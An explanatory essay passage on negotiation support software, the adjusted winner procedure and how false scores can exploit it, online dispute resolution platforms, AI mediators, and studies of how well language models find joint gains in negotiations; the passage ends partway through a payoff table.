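The lease has only two trades, so two people can find them by talking. A contract with eight issues and four options on each has 65,536 possible versions, too many to compare in conversation. Negotiation support systems are programs that collect each side's preferences and search for deals that both would prefer.

For the lease, such a program would first ask each side to score the terms in confidence. It would then add up the scores for each combination of terms and find that only leases with both trades are on the Pareto frontier. It would show the parties some efficient leases that both prefer to their current one, such as both trades at $1,950, $2,008 or $2,050.

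The parties would still have to choose one, and the landlord would gain $1,700 from the first and $2,900 from the last. Whoever designs the program can bias that choice. If the program showed only rents between $2,050 and $2,108, every suggestion would be a Pareto improvement on the signed lease, but the tenant would get less than a third of the new gain.

The best-documented system is INSPIRE. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System*, presented it as the first web-based system that people had tested and used for teaching and training in several countries. Its users play a bicycle maker and a parts supplier negotiating price, delivery time, payment time and a returns policy, with 180 possible contracts. Before they start, users decide for themselves what matters most to their company. INSPIRE turns their judgments into a score for every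 contract by conjoint analysis, which infers how much people care about each feature from how they rate whole packages. The users then exchange offers and messages. If they agree on an inefficient contract, INSPIRE shows them up to five efficient ones, none of which leaves either side worse off than the contract they already have.

Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, looked at what 528 users did after reaching an agreement.

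| Users who reached an agreement | Number |
|---|---|
| Agreement was already efficient | 210 |
| Agreement was inefficient, and the user declined to continue | 252 |
| User continued but didn't choose an efficient agreement | 26 |
| User continued and chose an efficient agreement | 40 |

Even with scores to help them, 60 percent of the users signed an inefficient contract. Only about one in five of those tried to improve it, and about one in eight ended up with an efficient one, although trying would have required only time.

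About 65 percent of the users who declined rated the scores extremely or very useful, compared with 60 percent of those who continued. How friendly the opponent had seemed, how many messages the user had sent and how much time was left also made no detectable difference to whether users continued. Those who continued had made more offers and had attached messages to more of them. Cray and Kersten suggest that exchanging offers may build momentum, but also that a long negotiation may have left people less happy with the result.

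Another possible explanation is that the contracts were imaginary. Someone who has finished a training exercise has little reason to keep working on it, while a landlord who could gain another $1,200 would probably at least look at the suggestions. But a real landlord might also be more suspicious of them.

In *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm*, Zulauf and Wagner (2023) measured how much software could add if people used it. They had 72 business students trained in the *Getting to Yes* method negotiate eight issues as a chocolate manufacturer and a retailer. In one version, both sides had to agree on every issue. In two others, each side could dictate the terms on four issues. The students' deals fell short of the frontier in all three versions, and by more when each side controlled four issues.

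The researchers then used the students' deals as the starting point for a modified version of adjusted winner, a procedure for dividing disputed items. Negotiators' scores rose by 3 to 5 percent on average, although in some pairs only one side gained. Efficiency improved most where each side controlled some issues, but individual gains were about the same in all three versions, so the software didn't make up for differences in power. Because the researchers had assigned the scores themselves, the procedure worked from the true values, which a real system can't count on having.

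Ernest Thiessen, an engineer who heads a software company, developed such systems for real disputes. *Computer-based method and apparatus for interactive computer-assisted negotiations*, the patent on his early program ICANS, describes a process in which each side enters its preferences and proposes at least one package it would accept. ICANS then uses linear programming, a method of optimizing under constraints, to look for equivalent packages that leave neither side less satisfied.

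Suppose the tenant proposes the plain lease at $1,950, which gains the tenant $1,200 and the landlord $600. A lease with both trades at about $2,058 is worth the same to the tenant but gains the landlord $3,000. The parties then have another $2,400 to divide, and the tenant hasn't had to tell the agent what the workshop is worth.

ICANS was a forerunner of Smartsettle, which Thiessen's company sells. In *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace*, Thiessen and McMahon applied a related product, One Accord, to a hypothetical environmental dispute. According to Thiessen and Holt (2017), Smartsettle keeps each side's preferences confidential on a neutral server and generates suggestions that aim at fairness and efficiency. In about 2011, Thiessen, Miniato and Hiebert listed Smartsettle, Cybersettle and Fair Outcomes as the commercially available systems among those they discussed. Cybersettle handles only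 one issue, on which each side submits secret bids. Smartsettle ONE, a version of Smartsettle, helped settle a British claim for about £2,000 in unpaid course fees, according to Law360's *Settlement of legal dispute using B.C.-produced robot mediator called first ever*. That case shows that people will settle a debt through software, but it offers little evidence about whether software can find trades.

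### How adjusted winner divides a dispute

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed adjusted winner for two parties who disagree about several items. An item can be a piece of property or, as NYU's *Adjusted Winner* website explains, "getting their way" on an issue. The procedure has three steps:

1. Each party divides 100 points among the items according to how much it wants each one.
2. Each item goes to the party that gave it more points.
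3. The party with the higher total hands over items until the totals are equal. It starts with the item for which the ratio of its own points to the other party's is lowest, and splits the last item if necessary.

Another landlord and tenant have settled the rent and can't reopen it, but they disagree about whether the tenant may have a workshop, who does the upkeep and who gets a parking space.

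| | Tenant's points | Landlord's points |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 50 | 20 |
| Upkeep | 20 | 50 |
| Parking space | 30 | 30 |

The tenant gets the workshop and the landlord gets their way on the upkeep. They tie on the parking space, and it doesn't matter who gets it at first. If the tenant does, the tenant has 80 points and the landlord 50. The tenant's ratio is 30/30 = 1 for the parking space and 50/20 = 2.5 for the workshop, so the tenant gives up some of the parking first. Each point the landlord gains there costs the tenant one point, compared with 2.5 for the workshop. If the tenant keeps a share p of the parking space, the totals are equal when

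50 + 30p = 50 + 30(1 − p),

which makes p one half. They might each use the space for six months, and both end up with 65 points. If they had halved every item instead, each would have had only 50.

Brams and Taylor proved that when both parties report their true scores, Adjusted Winner produces an efficient result that gives them equal points and leaves neither preferring the other's share. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) write in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that no other procedure that splits at most one item is always both efficient and equal in points. They add that people have used Adjusted Winner in divorce settlements, and that the agreement between Israel and Egypt under President Carter was very close to what the procedure would have predicted.

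Equal points mean that each party got the same fraction of what it wanted, not the same amount of money. If the landlord's 100 points stood for $5,000 and the tenant's for $500, a result of 65 points each would be worth $3,250 to the landlord and $325 to the tenant. Rich and Poor, in the example Luban discusses, would have just as much to argue about after using adjusted winner as before.

Splitting an item can also waste value when money is available. In the original lease, with the rent held at $2,000, the tenant would put 84 points on the workshop and 16 on avoiding the upkeep, while the landlord would put 79 on the upkeep and 21 on preventing the workshop. The tenant would start ahead, so adjusted winner would take the workshop away for 5 percent of the year, or about 18 days. This would cost the tenant $80 and gain the landlord only $20. Raising the rent by about $4 a month instead would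 also equalize their points, and would leave each of them $30 better off than the split would. In *Adjusted Winner*, Bredereck, Briman and colleagues (2026) propose letting the parties sell some items, which is another way around the practical trouble with splitting.

In other cases, sharing an item is worth more than the points credited for it. *Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Salame, describes two people who both need the same car, but only on weekends. If their plans clash on half the weekends, each can have the car 75 percent of the times they need it. Adjusted winner would credit each with only 50 points, because it assumes that half an item is worth half as much as the whole.

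### What a party gains by reporting false scores

Now suppose the second landlord knows the tenant's scores and reports 49 for the workshop, 21 for the upkeep and 30 for the parking space. The tenant still gets the workshop, by 50 points to 49, and the landlord still gets the upkeep, by 21 to 20. But the landlord seems to have won only 21 points and so gets nearly all of the parking space as compensation. The totals are equal when

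50 + 30p = 21 + 30(1 − p),

so p is 1/60. The tenant can park for about six days a year and ends up with 50.5 points. The landlord's reported total is also 50.5, but the landlord's true scores give 50 for the upkeep and 29.5 for the parking, or 79.5.

The result is still efficient, and the two true totals still add up to 130 points. The lie only moved 14.5 points from the tenant to the landlord. The tenant could lie in the same way by reporting 21, 49 and 30. Each cell below gives the tenant's true points, then the landlord's.

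| | Landlord honest | Landlord nearly copies the tenant's scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenant honest** | 65, 65 | 50.5, 79.5 |
| **Tenant nearly copies the landlord's scores** | 79.5, 50.5 | 35, 35 |

If both lie, the landlord wins the workshop issue and the tenant wins the upkeep issue. Each gets the issue the other values more, and both do worse than if they had split every issue equally. An honest party always gets at least 50 points by its own scores, whatever the other party reports. Pacuit and colleagues therefore call honesty the only safe policy, though not always the best one.

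A party that lies about its scores can also lose heavily if it guesses the other side's scores wrong. If the tenant's scores were really 40, 30 and 30, the landlord would win the workshop issue with the false report but lose the upkeep, and would end up with 25.5 points instead of the 60 an honest report would have brought.

Aziz and colleagues show that copying is close to the best a party can do when it knows the other's scores. With ordinary tie-breaking rules, it may be that whatever the two parties report, at least one could gain by changing its report. But there is always a pair of reports, one honest and the other a slightly altered copy of it, from which neither party could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its own. The honest party then gets about half of its points.

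So it matters which side knows more about the other. *Fair cake-cutting in practice* (2022) tested related procedures and found that people learned their opponents' preferences through repeated play and used that knowledge to increase their own shares. A letting agency that has dealt with hundreds of tenants can probably guess how a new one will score a parking space, while a tenant who rents a flat every few years knows much less about landlords. Even if the tenant never lies, a procedure that looks neutral could favor the agency.

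Schneider and Krämer (2004), in *The Limitations of Fair Division*, compared a simplified version of adjusted winner and another mathematical procedure with divide-and-choose, and concluded that the mathematical procedures had limited applicability.

### Why few negotiators use these tools

One obstacle is that scoring takes work. In Zulauf and Wagner's exercise, the eight issues had four options each, so a negotiator would have to supply 32 scores, and more if the value of one term depended on another. For example, a tenant who needs a van for the workshop would value the parking space more if the landlord allowed the workshop. Many people have never considered what a workshop is worth to them in dollars. Kersten and Lo, in *Aspire*, report that feedback from several thousand users of their web-based system pointed to a need for active help. They therefore added software agents to advise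 users and do some of the work.

Distrust is another obstacle. A landlord who enters a true reservation value has to trust that the company running the server won't pass it on and that the program doesn't favor the other side. The stronger side may also see little reason to take part. Zulauf and Wagner cite research suggesting that negotiators who think they are more powerful are less willing to state their preferences openly.

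Misreporting is harder to fix, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to software. A party can gain by lying to a program, just as the agent could by lying to a neutral. If the program splits the new gain equally and the tenant says the workshop is worth $1,000 instead of $1,600, the rent is about $1,983 instead of $2,008, and the tenant gains $300 more than by telling the truth.

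The tenant's lie happens to leave each side with a total gain of $2,100, which cancels out the inequality of the first deal. A tenant who thought the first rent unfair might feel justified in lying, but the landlord could misstate the numbers in the same way.

Language models could make scoring much easier. A model could ask the landlord about last year's repair bills and whether they would accept a workshop for another $40 a month, then turn the answers into scores. In Project Deal, Claude learned enough from interviewing participants to trade for them. That is decent evidence that a conversation can replace a form for trades of cheap single items, but weak evidence about leases or labor contracts, where the model would have to learn how much of one term a person would give up for another.

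Rough estimates would often be enough to find the trades. The upkeep is worth $1,500 to the landlord and costs the tenant $300, so a model could halve the first figure and double the second and still correctly recommend the trade. Dividing the gain takes more accuracy. If a model honestly but wrongly valued the workshop at $1,000, it would lower the rent by $25 a month, the same amount as the tenant's lie did.

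Interviews also do little to reduce distrust or misreporting. A leaked transcript in which the landlord explains what they want, and how badly, reveals more than a leaked table of scores. People can understate how much they value a workshop as easily when talking to a language model as when filling in a form.

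## Online dispute resolution and AI mediators in place of partisan agents

A program that collects both sides' scores and suggests packages already serves both parties, although each usually still has an agent. The parties could also replace their agents with one neutral, a person or system that helps both without representing either. This seems to remove the conflict between loyalty and fairness, because a neutral has the same duties to the landlord as to the tenant. But it also leaves nobody with the job of arguing for either of them.

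### What a neutral can do that two agents can't

A mediator can ask both sides about a package without passing on their answers. Suppose the mediator asks the landlord and the tenant separately whether they would sign a lease with both trades at $2,000, and promises to report only if both agree. If the tenant says yes and the landlord says no, the tenant can work out that the landlord refused. But the landlord doesn't learn that the tenant was willing, so can't treat $2,000 as the starting point for the next demand.

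According to *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), complex negotiations over many connected issues almost always need a mediator. The mediator can ask about the parties' preferences a little at a time and stop after finding a deal that can't be improved for both sides, whereas some auctions require bidders to report all their preferences in advance.

A neutral third party can also tell the two sides only that a deal is possible. When Erdogan and colleagues had language models haggle over a single price, GPT-5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1 when it knew both sides' limits and 0.77 when it knew only that a deal was possible. Grok 4.7 also scored lower when it knew both limits. For at least some models, this is a reason to let only the neutral party know the exact limits of both sides.

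Even if the mediator announces only whether a deal is possible, the parties have a reason to misstate their limits. If a landlord overstates the lowest rent they would accept and the mediator announces that a deal is possible, the landlord learns that the tenant would pay at least the overstated amount. If the tenant's limit is lower than that, the mediator announces that no deal is possible, and they may lose a lease that would have suited both.

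Blind bidding, which Cybersettle uses, applies the same idea to a single number. Each side secretly enters a figure, and if the figures cross or come within an agreed margin, the program settles at the midpoint. Otherwise, it discloses only that they haven't settled. If the landlord and the tenant have agreed on both trades, and the landlord enters $2,000 and the tenant $2,050, they sign at $2,025.

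The margin helps parties who are slightly too cautious, but it also rewards them for understating how far they would go. If the margin is $75 and the tenant expects the landlord to enter $2,000, the tenant can enter $1,930 and sign at $1,965, saving $720 a year. If the landlord reasons the same way and enters $2,120, they don't settle. Blind bidding also can't find trades, so parties who used it at the start would get a rent for the plain lease without ever mentioning the workshop.

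For a dispute with many terms, a mediator can write a single negotiating text, a draft agreement that neither side has proposed. The mediator asks each side what is wrong with it, redrafts it until no further improvement seems possible, and only then asks both sides for a yes or no. Fisher and Ury's example in *Getting to Yes* is the Camp David talks of September 1978, where American mediators worked through some 23 drafts in 13 days before recommending a text that Egypt and Israel accepted.

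If a mediator drafted the lease this way, the landlord might complain about the cost of repairs and the tenant about the ban on a workshop, and the next draft could include both trades. Neither side would have to concede anything, because neither had made a demand. The tenant would also have less reason to distrust a workshop clause than if the landlord's agent had proposed it. But a mediator who writes the drafts has a lot of influence over the result, and may overlook interests that nobody raises. The Camp David accords partly concerned the future of the West Bank and Gaza, but no Palestinian representatives took part in the talks.

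### What the parties give up

If the tenant knows only about the recent lettings at $2,100, the tenant's own agent would look for the neighbors' lower rents and argue from them. A mediator who knows those rents must either mention them, which will probably cost the landlord money, or keep quiet, which will probably cost the tenant money.

The parties could require the mediator to tell both sides about every relevant standard. That seems fairer, but it helps the side that knows less, so a well-informed landlord may not agree.

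A neutral may also be able to settle only part of a claim. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes a buyer whose new phone catches fire and burns the buyer's family. The online marketplace's dispute process can refund the price of the phone, but it can't award anything for the burns. A lawyer for the buyer would point this out and consider a lawsuit.

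### Getting both sides to take part

Online neutrals have often struggled to get the second party to take part. The European Union ran a website that let consumers ask online traders to take a complaint to an approved dispute resolution body. Traders had to link to the website but could refuse the request. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which abolished the website, reports that it had two to three million visitors a year. Traders responded positively to only 2 percent of complaints, so about 200 cases a year reached a dispute resolution body. These figures imply about 10,000 complaints a year, or at most one for every 200 visitors. The EU decided that so few cases didn't justify the cost. The website stopped taking complaints in March 2025 and closed that July.

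eBay had much more power over its users, because it could suspend their accounts and its payment company, PayPal, could return a buyer's money. Colin Rule, the first eBay employee to work full-time on disputes, describes the process as a staircase in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017). Software first helped the person complaining to identify the problem, and then helped the buyer and seller negotiate. If they couldn't agree, eBay or PayPal decided. Either side could move the case to the next step. In the version that Del Duca and colleagues describe, a buyer who had got nowhere with the seller after three business days could ask eBay to decide, and eBay responded within 48 hours.

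eBay needed the last step because some sellers, who already had the buyer's money, were better off stalling. The possibility of a decision gave them a reason to settle earlier, so eBay was never only a mediator.

Some of its other methods would suit any mediator. Angry opening messages usually led to angry exchanges, so the software wrote the buyer's first message from a form. Many disputes were about who should pay to return an item, so eBay asked sellers to state their return terms in the listing. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30 percent in the next quarter.

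Rule (2010), in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, reported that eBay and PayPal handled more than 60 million disputes a year and that software alone resolved 90 percent of them. These figures are strong evidence that software can handle a huge number of small disputes, but weaker evidence that it helps people agree, because tens of millions of the cases concerned unpaid auction bids, where a dissatisfied seller could end the matter by giving the buyer a penalty mark. Rule also had an interest in the method's reputation, because he later co-founded Modria, which sold dispute resolution software.

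Rechtwijzer, a Dutch platform for divorcing couples, used Modria's software and came closer to integrative bargaining. According to *Rechtwijzer*, an account by HiiL, the Hague institute that helped build the platform, each partner answered questions separately, and then the couple worked out agreements on children, housing, money and maintenance. The platform based the process on interests but also told both partners the legal rules on property and child support, which resembles the rule that a mediator must share every relevant standard. A neutral lawyer reviewed the result.

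In nearly 60 percent of the cases started, the other partner joined and the couple completed and registered the separation. More than 70 percent of participants found the process fair to a great or very great extent. HiiL also claims that courts approved every agreement that the platform's lawyers had reviewed. These figures come from the platform's builders, and couples willing to use a shared website probably get along better than most.

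The partnership behind Rechtwijzer ended in March 2017. Legal Futures' *Pioneering ODR platform to rein in ambitions after commercial setback* reports that the platform handled about 700 of roughly 35,000 Dutch divorces a year. HiiL blames, among other things, a lack of marketing and legal aid boards that spent most of their money on lawyers. Some of Rechtwijzer's designers thought the main problem was that the other partner often wouldn't join, and that only strong incentives, such as a court's power to decide a case by default, would change this. HiiL's *Case study One Stop Shop Uitelkaar* (2022) describes a successor platform, Uitelkaar.nl, which offers subsidies to users with low incomes.

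British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has the power that those designers wanted. It is an online public tribunal for small claims, condominium disputes, some car accident claims and a few other matters. A free questionnaire first gives people legal information. Those who file a claim can then negotiate on a private platform, and if that fails, a tribunal case manager helps them look for an agreement. If they still disagree, a tribunal member makes a decision that courts can enforce. A respondent who ignores the claim usually loses by default.

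According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, people used the questionnaire 35,146 times, and about a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal closed 6,928 disputes.

| How disputes ended, April 2024 to March 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or withdrawal | 3,740 | 54% |
| Final decision | 1,598 | 23% |
| Default or failure to follow the rules | 1,097 | 16% |
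| Tribunal refused the claim | 493 | 7% |

It's hard to tell how many of the 3,740 were real settlements. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's website, applicants withdrew 232 small claims in one month of 2026, while the tribunal recorded only 22 as resolved by agreement. Many people withdraw a claim because they have settled it, but others presumably give up.

HiiL worried in 2017 that online small claims schemes like this one would remain token reforms. Since then the tribunal has taken on more kinds of dispute, and new claims rose by 66 percent in the three years to 2025. Its budget didn't keep up, and the average time to close a dispute rose from 150 days to 277 in two years. The tribunal's budget also has to cover case managers, which is one reason to ask whether a language model could do some of their work.

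### Experiments with AI mediators

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024), an early system for finding common ground with a language model, worked much like a single negotiating text. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a group statement and revised it after they criticized it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. But the groups were looking for a statement they could endorse, and nobody had to give up money or a legal claim.

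Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation in an angrier setting. They recruited 164 people online to play a seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, always played the buyer. The two sides argued about a refund, the bad reviews they had written of each other, and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues, so the researchers could score any deal. Some pairs had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had another recruit as mediator, and some had none. The human and AI mediators could see both sides' points.

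| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Share of chances to speak at which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | 7% | |

The differences in the share of disputes without a deal could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). A study would need roughly 800 disputes in each condition to detect a gap of seven points reliably. The difference in trade-off suggestions was much clearer. In one dispute, the AI suggested that the buyer apologize and that the seller remove a review and give a 20 percent store credit. In another, a human mediator told the parties only that both would have to compromise.

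The AI mediator also seemed to help more when the two sides had different priorities. As their priorities differed more, joint points rose faster under AI mediation than under human mediation, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch compared AI mediation only with human mediation here, so the result doesn't show that AI mediation finds more joint gains than no mediation.

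The negativity of sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI stepped in, and didn't change significantly in the other conditions. Another language model rated the messages, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's ratings for anger but not at all for fear.

The human mediators were untrained, and the buyer was never a person. The results suggest that an AI mediator is better at thinking of trades than an untrained person with a page of instructions, but they don't suggest that it could replace a professional.

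An AI could also help before the two sides meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 20 people prepared for mediation by talking privately with an AI system, and 18 by talking with a human mediator. Both groups came to trust the mediator more and felt more confident about the outcome. The AI was better at inferring what people thought, but only the group with human mediators became significantly more confident in their own negotiating. These were short-term reports from small groups.

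Results for larger groups are less encouraging. *ProMediate* (2025) tested AI mediators in simulated negotiations with several parties and issues. The mediators could improve how the talks went but didn't consistently bring the parties closer to consensus.

### Whether the neutral is neutral

Neutrals depend on whoever pays them. eBay paid for its dispute process because it expected to save on customer service and keep people trading. Rule first thought that a marketplace with no stake in a sale could be a credible mediator, but found that users rarely saw eBay as impartial, since it also set their fees and could suspend their accounts. Public funding doesn't fully remove this dependence. British Columbia's government sets the tribunal's budget, and many of the accident claims the tribunal hears are disputes with ICBC, the province's public insurer. An observer could reasonably ask the tribunal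 to publish how often ICBC wins, though this arrangement isn't evidence of bias.

Some parties also use the same system repeatedly. Rule thought that eBay's sellers had a systematic advantage over buyers because they had more experience and resources. A letting agency that used the same mediator for every lease would likewise learn how it responded to different arguments, while a tenant might use it only once.

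Bias can be worse if one side chooses the neutral. Under the international procedure for disputes over internet domain names, the complainant picked the provider. Cases went to providers with a reputation for favoring complainants, so a fairer provider lost business. When eBay set up a process for car dealers who objected to unfair reviews, it assigned cases to three outside providers in rotation. This gave each provider a reason to keep its results close to those of the other two.

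Neutrals may also press people to settle. The mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment could earn a bonus only if the parties agreed. A mediator with the same incentive would earn the same bonus from a lease at $1,820 as from one at $2,150, and the easiest way to get an agreement would be to push whichever side gave in more easily. The Civil Resolution Tribunal usually refunds fees to people who settle, which encourages settlements that save everyone time but also rewards an applicant for accepting less than the claim was worth.

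Bias in a language model would be harder to see. ProMediate warns that AI mediators might favor some participants because of their demographic group. Instructions can introduce bias too. Hale and Gratch told their mediators to step in when one party made unreasonable demands, but did not define "unreasonable." An AI mediator with that instruction would have to decide whether $2,150 is an unreasonable rent, and the answer might depend on whether its training data contained more advice for landlords or for tenants.

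People may also trust an AI mediator more than the evidence justifies. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, some respondents expected AI mediation to be free of human bias, while others approved of it only with a human involved.

One advantage of AI mediators is that an auditor can run the same dispute many times. The auditor could give the mediator the lease's true values a thousand times and record the average rent it proposes, then repeat the test after changing only the parties' names, their writing style, or which of them pays the provider. If the average rose from $1,983 to $2,030, the landlord would be getting $564 more a year for a reason unrelated to the lease. Nobody could test a human mediator this way, because the mediator would remember the earlier rounds.

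Such an audit wouldn't show whether the mediator's rule for dividing the gain was good. It would also go out of date if the provider changed the model or its instructions. An auditor who checked real cases would have to read what the parties had said in confidence, so the parties would have to trust the auditor too.

### Two agents with a neutral between them

A single neutral makes most sense when the stakes are small, the parties are about equally well informed, and clear standards exist. Cost used to be the strongest argument for it. The average eBay dispute involved about $100, and Rule notes that hardly anyone would pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute, let alone hire a representative. AI agents weaken this argument, because an agent for each side may soon cost little more than one mediator for both.

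The case for partisan agents is stronger when one side knows much less than the other. For example, a tenant's agent can find evidence that the tenant lacks, and can advise the tenant to walk away without having to consider the landlord's interests. Similarly, HiiL found that conflict-of-interest rules restricted lawyers from serving both partners in a divorce, even when the couple might have preferred it.

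The parties could also keep their agents and put a neutral mediator between them. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with a neutral model that proposed terms, which each side's agent privately accepted or rejected. The mediator did best when it had full information about both sides, although agents bargaining directly often did better with less information. For the lease, each agent would give the mediator its principal's values, and the mediator would find the two trades and propose a rent. If it proposed $2,100, the tenant's agent could reject that and send the mediator the neighbors' rents.

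Agents could still lie to the neutral, or turn down good proposals in the hope of better ones. A limit on the number of proposals would discourage stalling, but an agent who misjudged the last one could lose the whole $4,200. The tenant's agent is supposed to catch the neutral's mistakes, but if one company supplies all three systems, both may run on the same model and undervalue the workshop, making the agent less likely to notice. An agent from a different company, paid for by the tenant, would protect the tenant better.

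## How well language models find joint gains

Whether the landlord and the tenant use two AI agents or one AI mediator, the system has to recognize that the upkeep and the workshop are worth trading. Researchers test this ability by having language models negotiate cases in which every possible deal has a value the researchers can calculate. Some models come within about a point of the best possible result, while others do little better than a random draw. Some of that spread comes from the cases and the scoring.

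### Scoring a negotiation

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Another is joint value as a share of the maximum, which Zhu and colleagues call efficiency in PieArena. Researchers can also check whether a deal is on the Pareto frontier, or how far it falls from it, and whether the parties settled a compatible issue at the outcome they both wanted. They can also calculate each side's share of the gain.

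These measures can disagree, as five possible results of the lease negotiation illustrate.

| Result | Joint value | Share of maximum | On the frontier? | Landlord's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | 0% | No | |
| Plain lease at $2,000 | $1,800 | 43% | No | 67% |
| Workshop only, rent fixed at $2,000 | $3,000 | 71% | Yes | 27% |
| Both trades at $2,000 | $4,200 | 100% | Yes | 55% |
| Both trades at $2,150 | $4,200 | 100% | Yes | 98% |

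The lease with only the workshop is on the frontier because adding the upkeep would cost the tenant $300, and with the rent fixed the landlord can't compensate the tenant. That lease is still $1,200 short of the maximum. A deal can also be off the frontier but close to the maximum. For example, the lease with both trades misses only $60 in joint gain if it leaves out the service package.

Percentages also depend on the baseline a researcher chooses. The figures above measure only what the parties gain over walking away. The flat is worth $24,600 a year to the tenant, and a researcher who counted that whole amount would find that the plain lease achieves 91 percent of the maximum instead of 43 percent. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare directly.

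The agreement rate is the least informative measure of joint gains. If a hundred pairs all signed the plain lease, their agreement rate would be perfect, but they would miss $240,000 a year in joint gains.

### High agreement, poor deals

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with language models. They wrote 40 cases about job offers and supplier contracts. Each case had five issues with five possible settings each, making 3,125 possible deals, and each side had a private table of how many points each setting was worth. The two sides wanted the same outcome on one issue and opposite outcomes on another. They weighted two others differently, so they could trade concessions on them, and the last mattered little to either side. Models from two unnamed families negotiated in 160 pairs.

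The pairs reached a deal 96.2 percent of the time, in about six turns. Only one of the 154 deals (0.7 percent) was on the Pareto frontier. The average deal lost 20.5 percent of the available joint value. On the compatible issue, where the parties only had to notice that they wanted the same thing, 76.6 percent of the deals missed the best outcome.

Li and colleagues compared these results with the average of all the deals both sides would have accepted, which is what the parties could expect from picking one at random.

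| | Model pairs | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| On the frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models did clearly better than chance only on joint value. The frontier figure is less bad than it sounds, because with so many possible deals, a small mistake on a minor issue is enough to miss the frontier. The result on the compatible issue is more serious. People miss compatible issues too, but in Thompson's simulation 61 percent of human pairs got both compatible issues right.

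In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), models negotiated 9,840 supply contracts and reached agreement in 98.9 percent of them, but some agreements left one party worse off than no deal. The weakest of three tiers of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest.

Instructions may help prevent such mistakes. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models haggle over prices in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of them, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so any deal would have been a mistake. Sellers accepted a loss in at most 2.3 percent of these cases and buyers in at most 0.4 percent. The models' instructions told them to check every price against their limit before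 deciding, while Liang and Xu deliberately left out such safeguards.

A principal would have trouble spotting a poor deal from the conversation. Li and colleagues describe their agents as polite and cooperative and point out that neither the transcript nor a satisfaction survey would reveal the lost value. Participants in Project Deal mostly didn't notice when a weaker model had represented them, which is some evidence for this.

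### Why some models come close to the maximum

The strongest models Liang and Xu tested achieved 98.9 percent of the largest possible surplus, compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest tier. These figures do not account for delay. The models took about three rounds to agree, while ideal bargainers would have taken 1.25. If the value of a deal shrank with each round, the delay would reduce the surplus by 21 to 34 percent. Liang and Xu treat this calculation as a stress test, since two programs can exchange a few more messages in seconds.

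Even without delay, Liang and Xu's results look very different from Li and colleagues'. One reason may be that the studies used different models. Liang and Xu tested nine, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and estimate that capability explains about two thirds of the variation in efficiency that their design produced. Li and colleagues don't name their models, so we can't tell how far weaker models explain their results.

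The cases also differed in difficulty. Liang and Xu's buyer and seller had to agree only on a quantity and a payment. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of complexity more directly by having groups of three trade colored chips that each player valued differently. When the number of colors rose from two to four, every kind of player, human or machine, achieved a smaller share of the maximum.

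Another difference is how much information the models had about each other. Liang and Xu gave both sides the formulas for each other's payoffs, so the seller lacked only the buyer's information about demand. Li and colleagues' agents had to work out the other side's priorities from the conversation. After each negotiation, Li and colleagues asked a model what the other side wanted most. It was right 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and it recognized the compatible issue only 36.9 percent of the time. Its confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so a principal couldn't rely on an agent like this to flag its bad guesses.

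Part of the trouble was that the model projected its own priorities onto the other side. Li and colleagues showed it the same transcripts and changed only its own table of points. It identified the other side's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when the two sides' priorities matched, and 51.6 percent when its own were reversed. A model that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answers both times. An agent that makes this mistake would miss the lease trades for much the same reason as people who make the fixed-sum error.

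Misreading the other side doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however. The half of the pairs that understood each other better lost 20.0 percent of the joint value, and the other half lost 21.3 percent. The pairs with better understanding did find the best outcome on the compatible issue more often, 26.7 percent of the time compared with 18.8 percent. Lying doesn't explain much either. Pairs allowed to misrepresent their priorities lost only about two percentage points more than pairs told to be honest, and that gap could be chance.

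Models can also miss joint gains that are easy to see. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba model, represent three groups. One representative saw what all four plans would pay each group and chose a single plan to put to a vote. If anyone voted no, every group got the fallback. The payoffs in one game were as follows.

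| Plan | Proposer's group | Group that made the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

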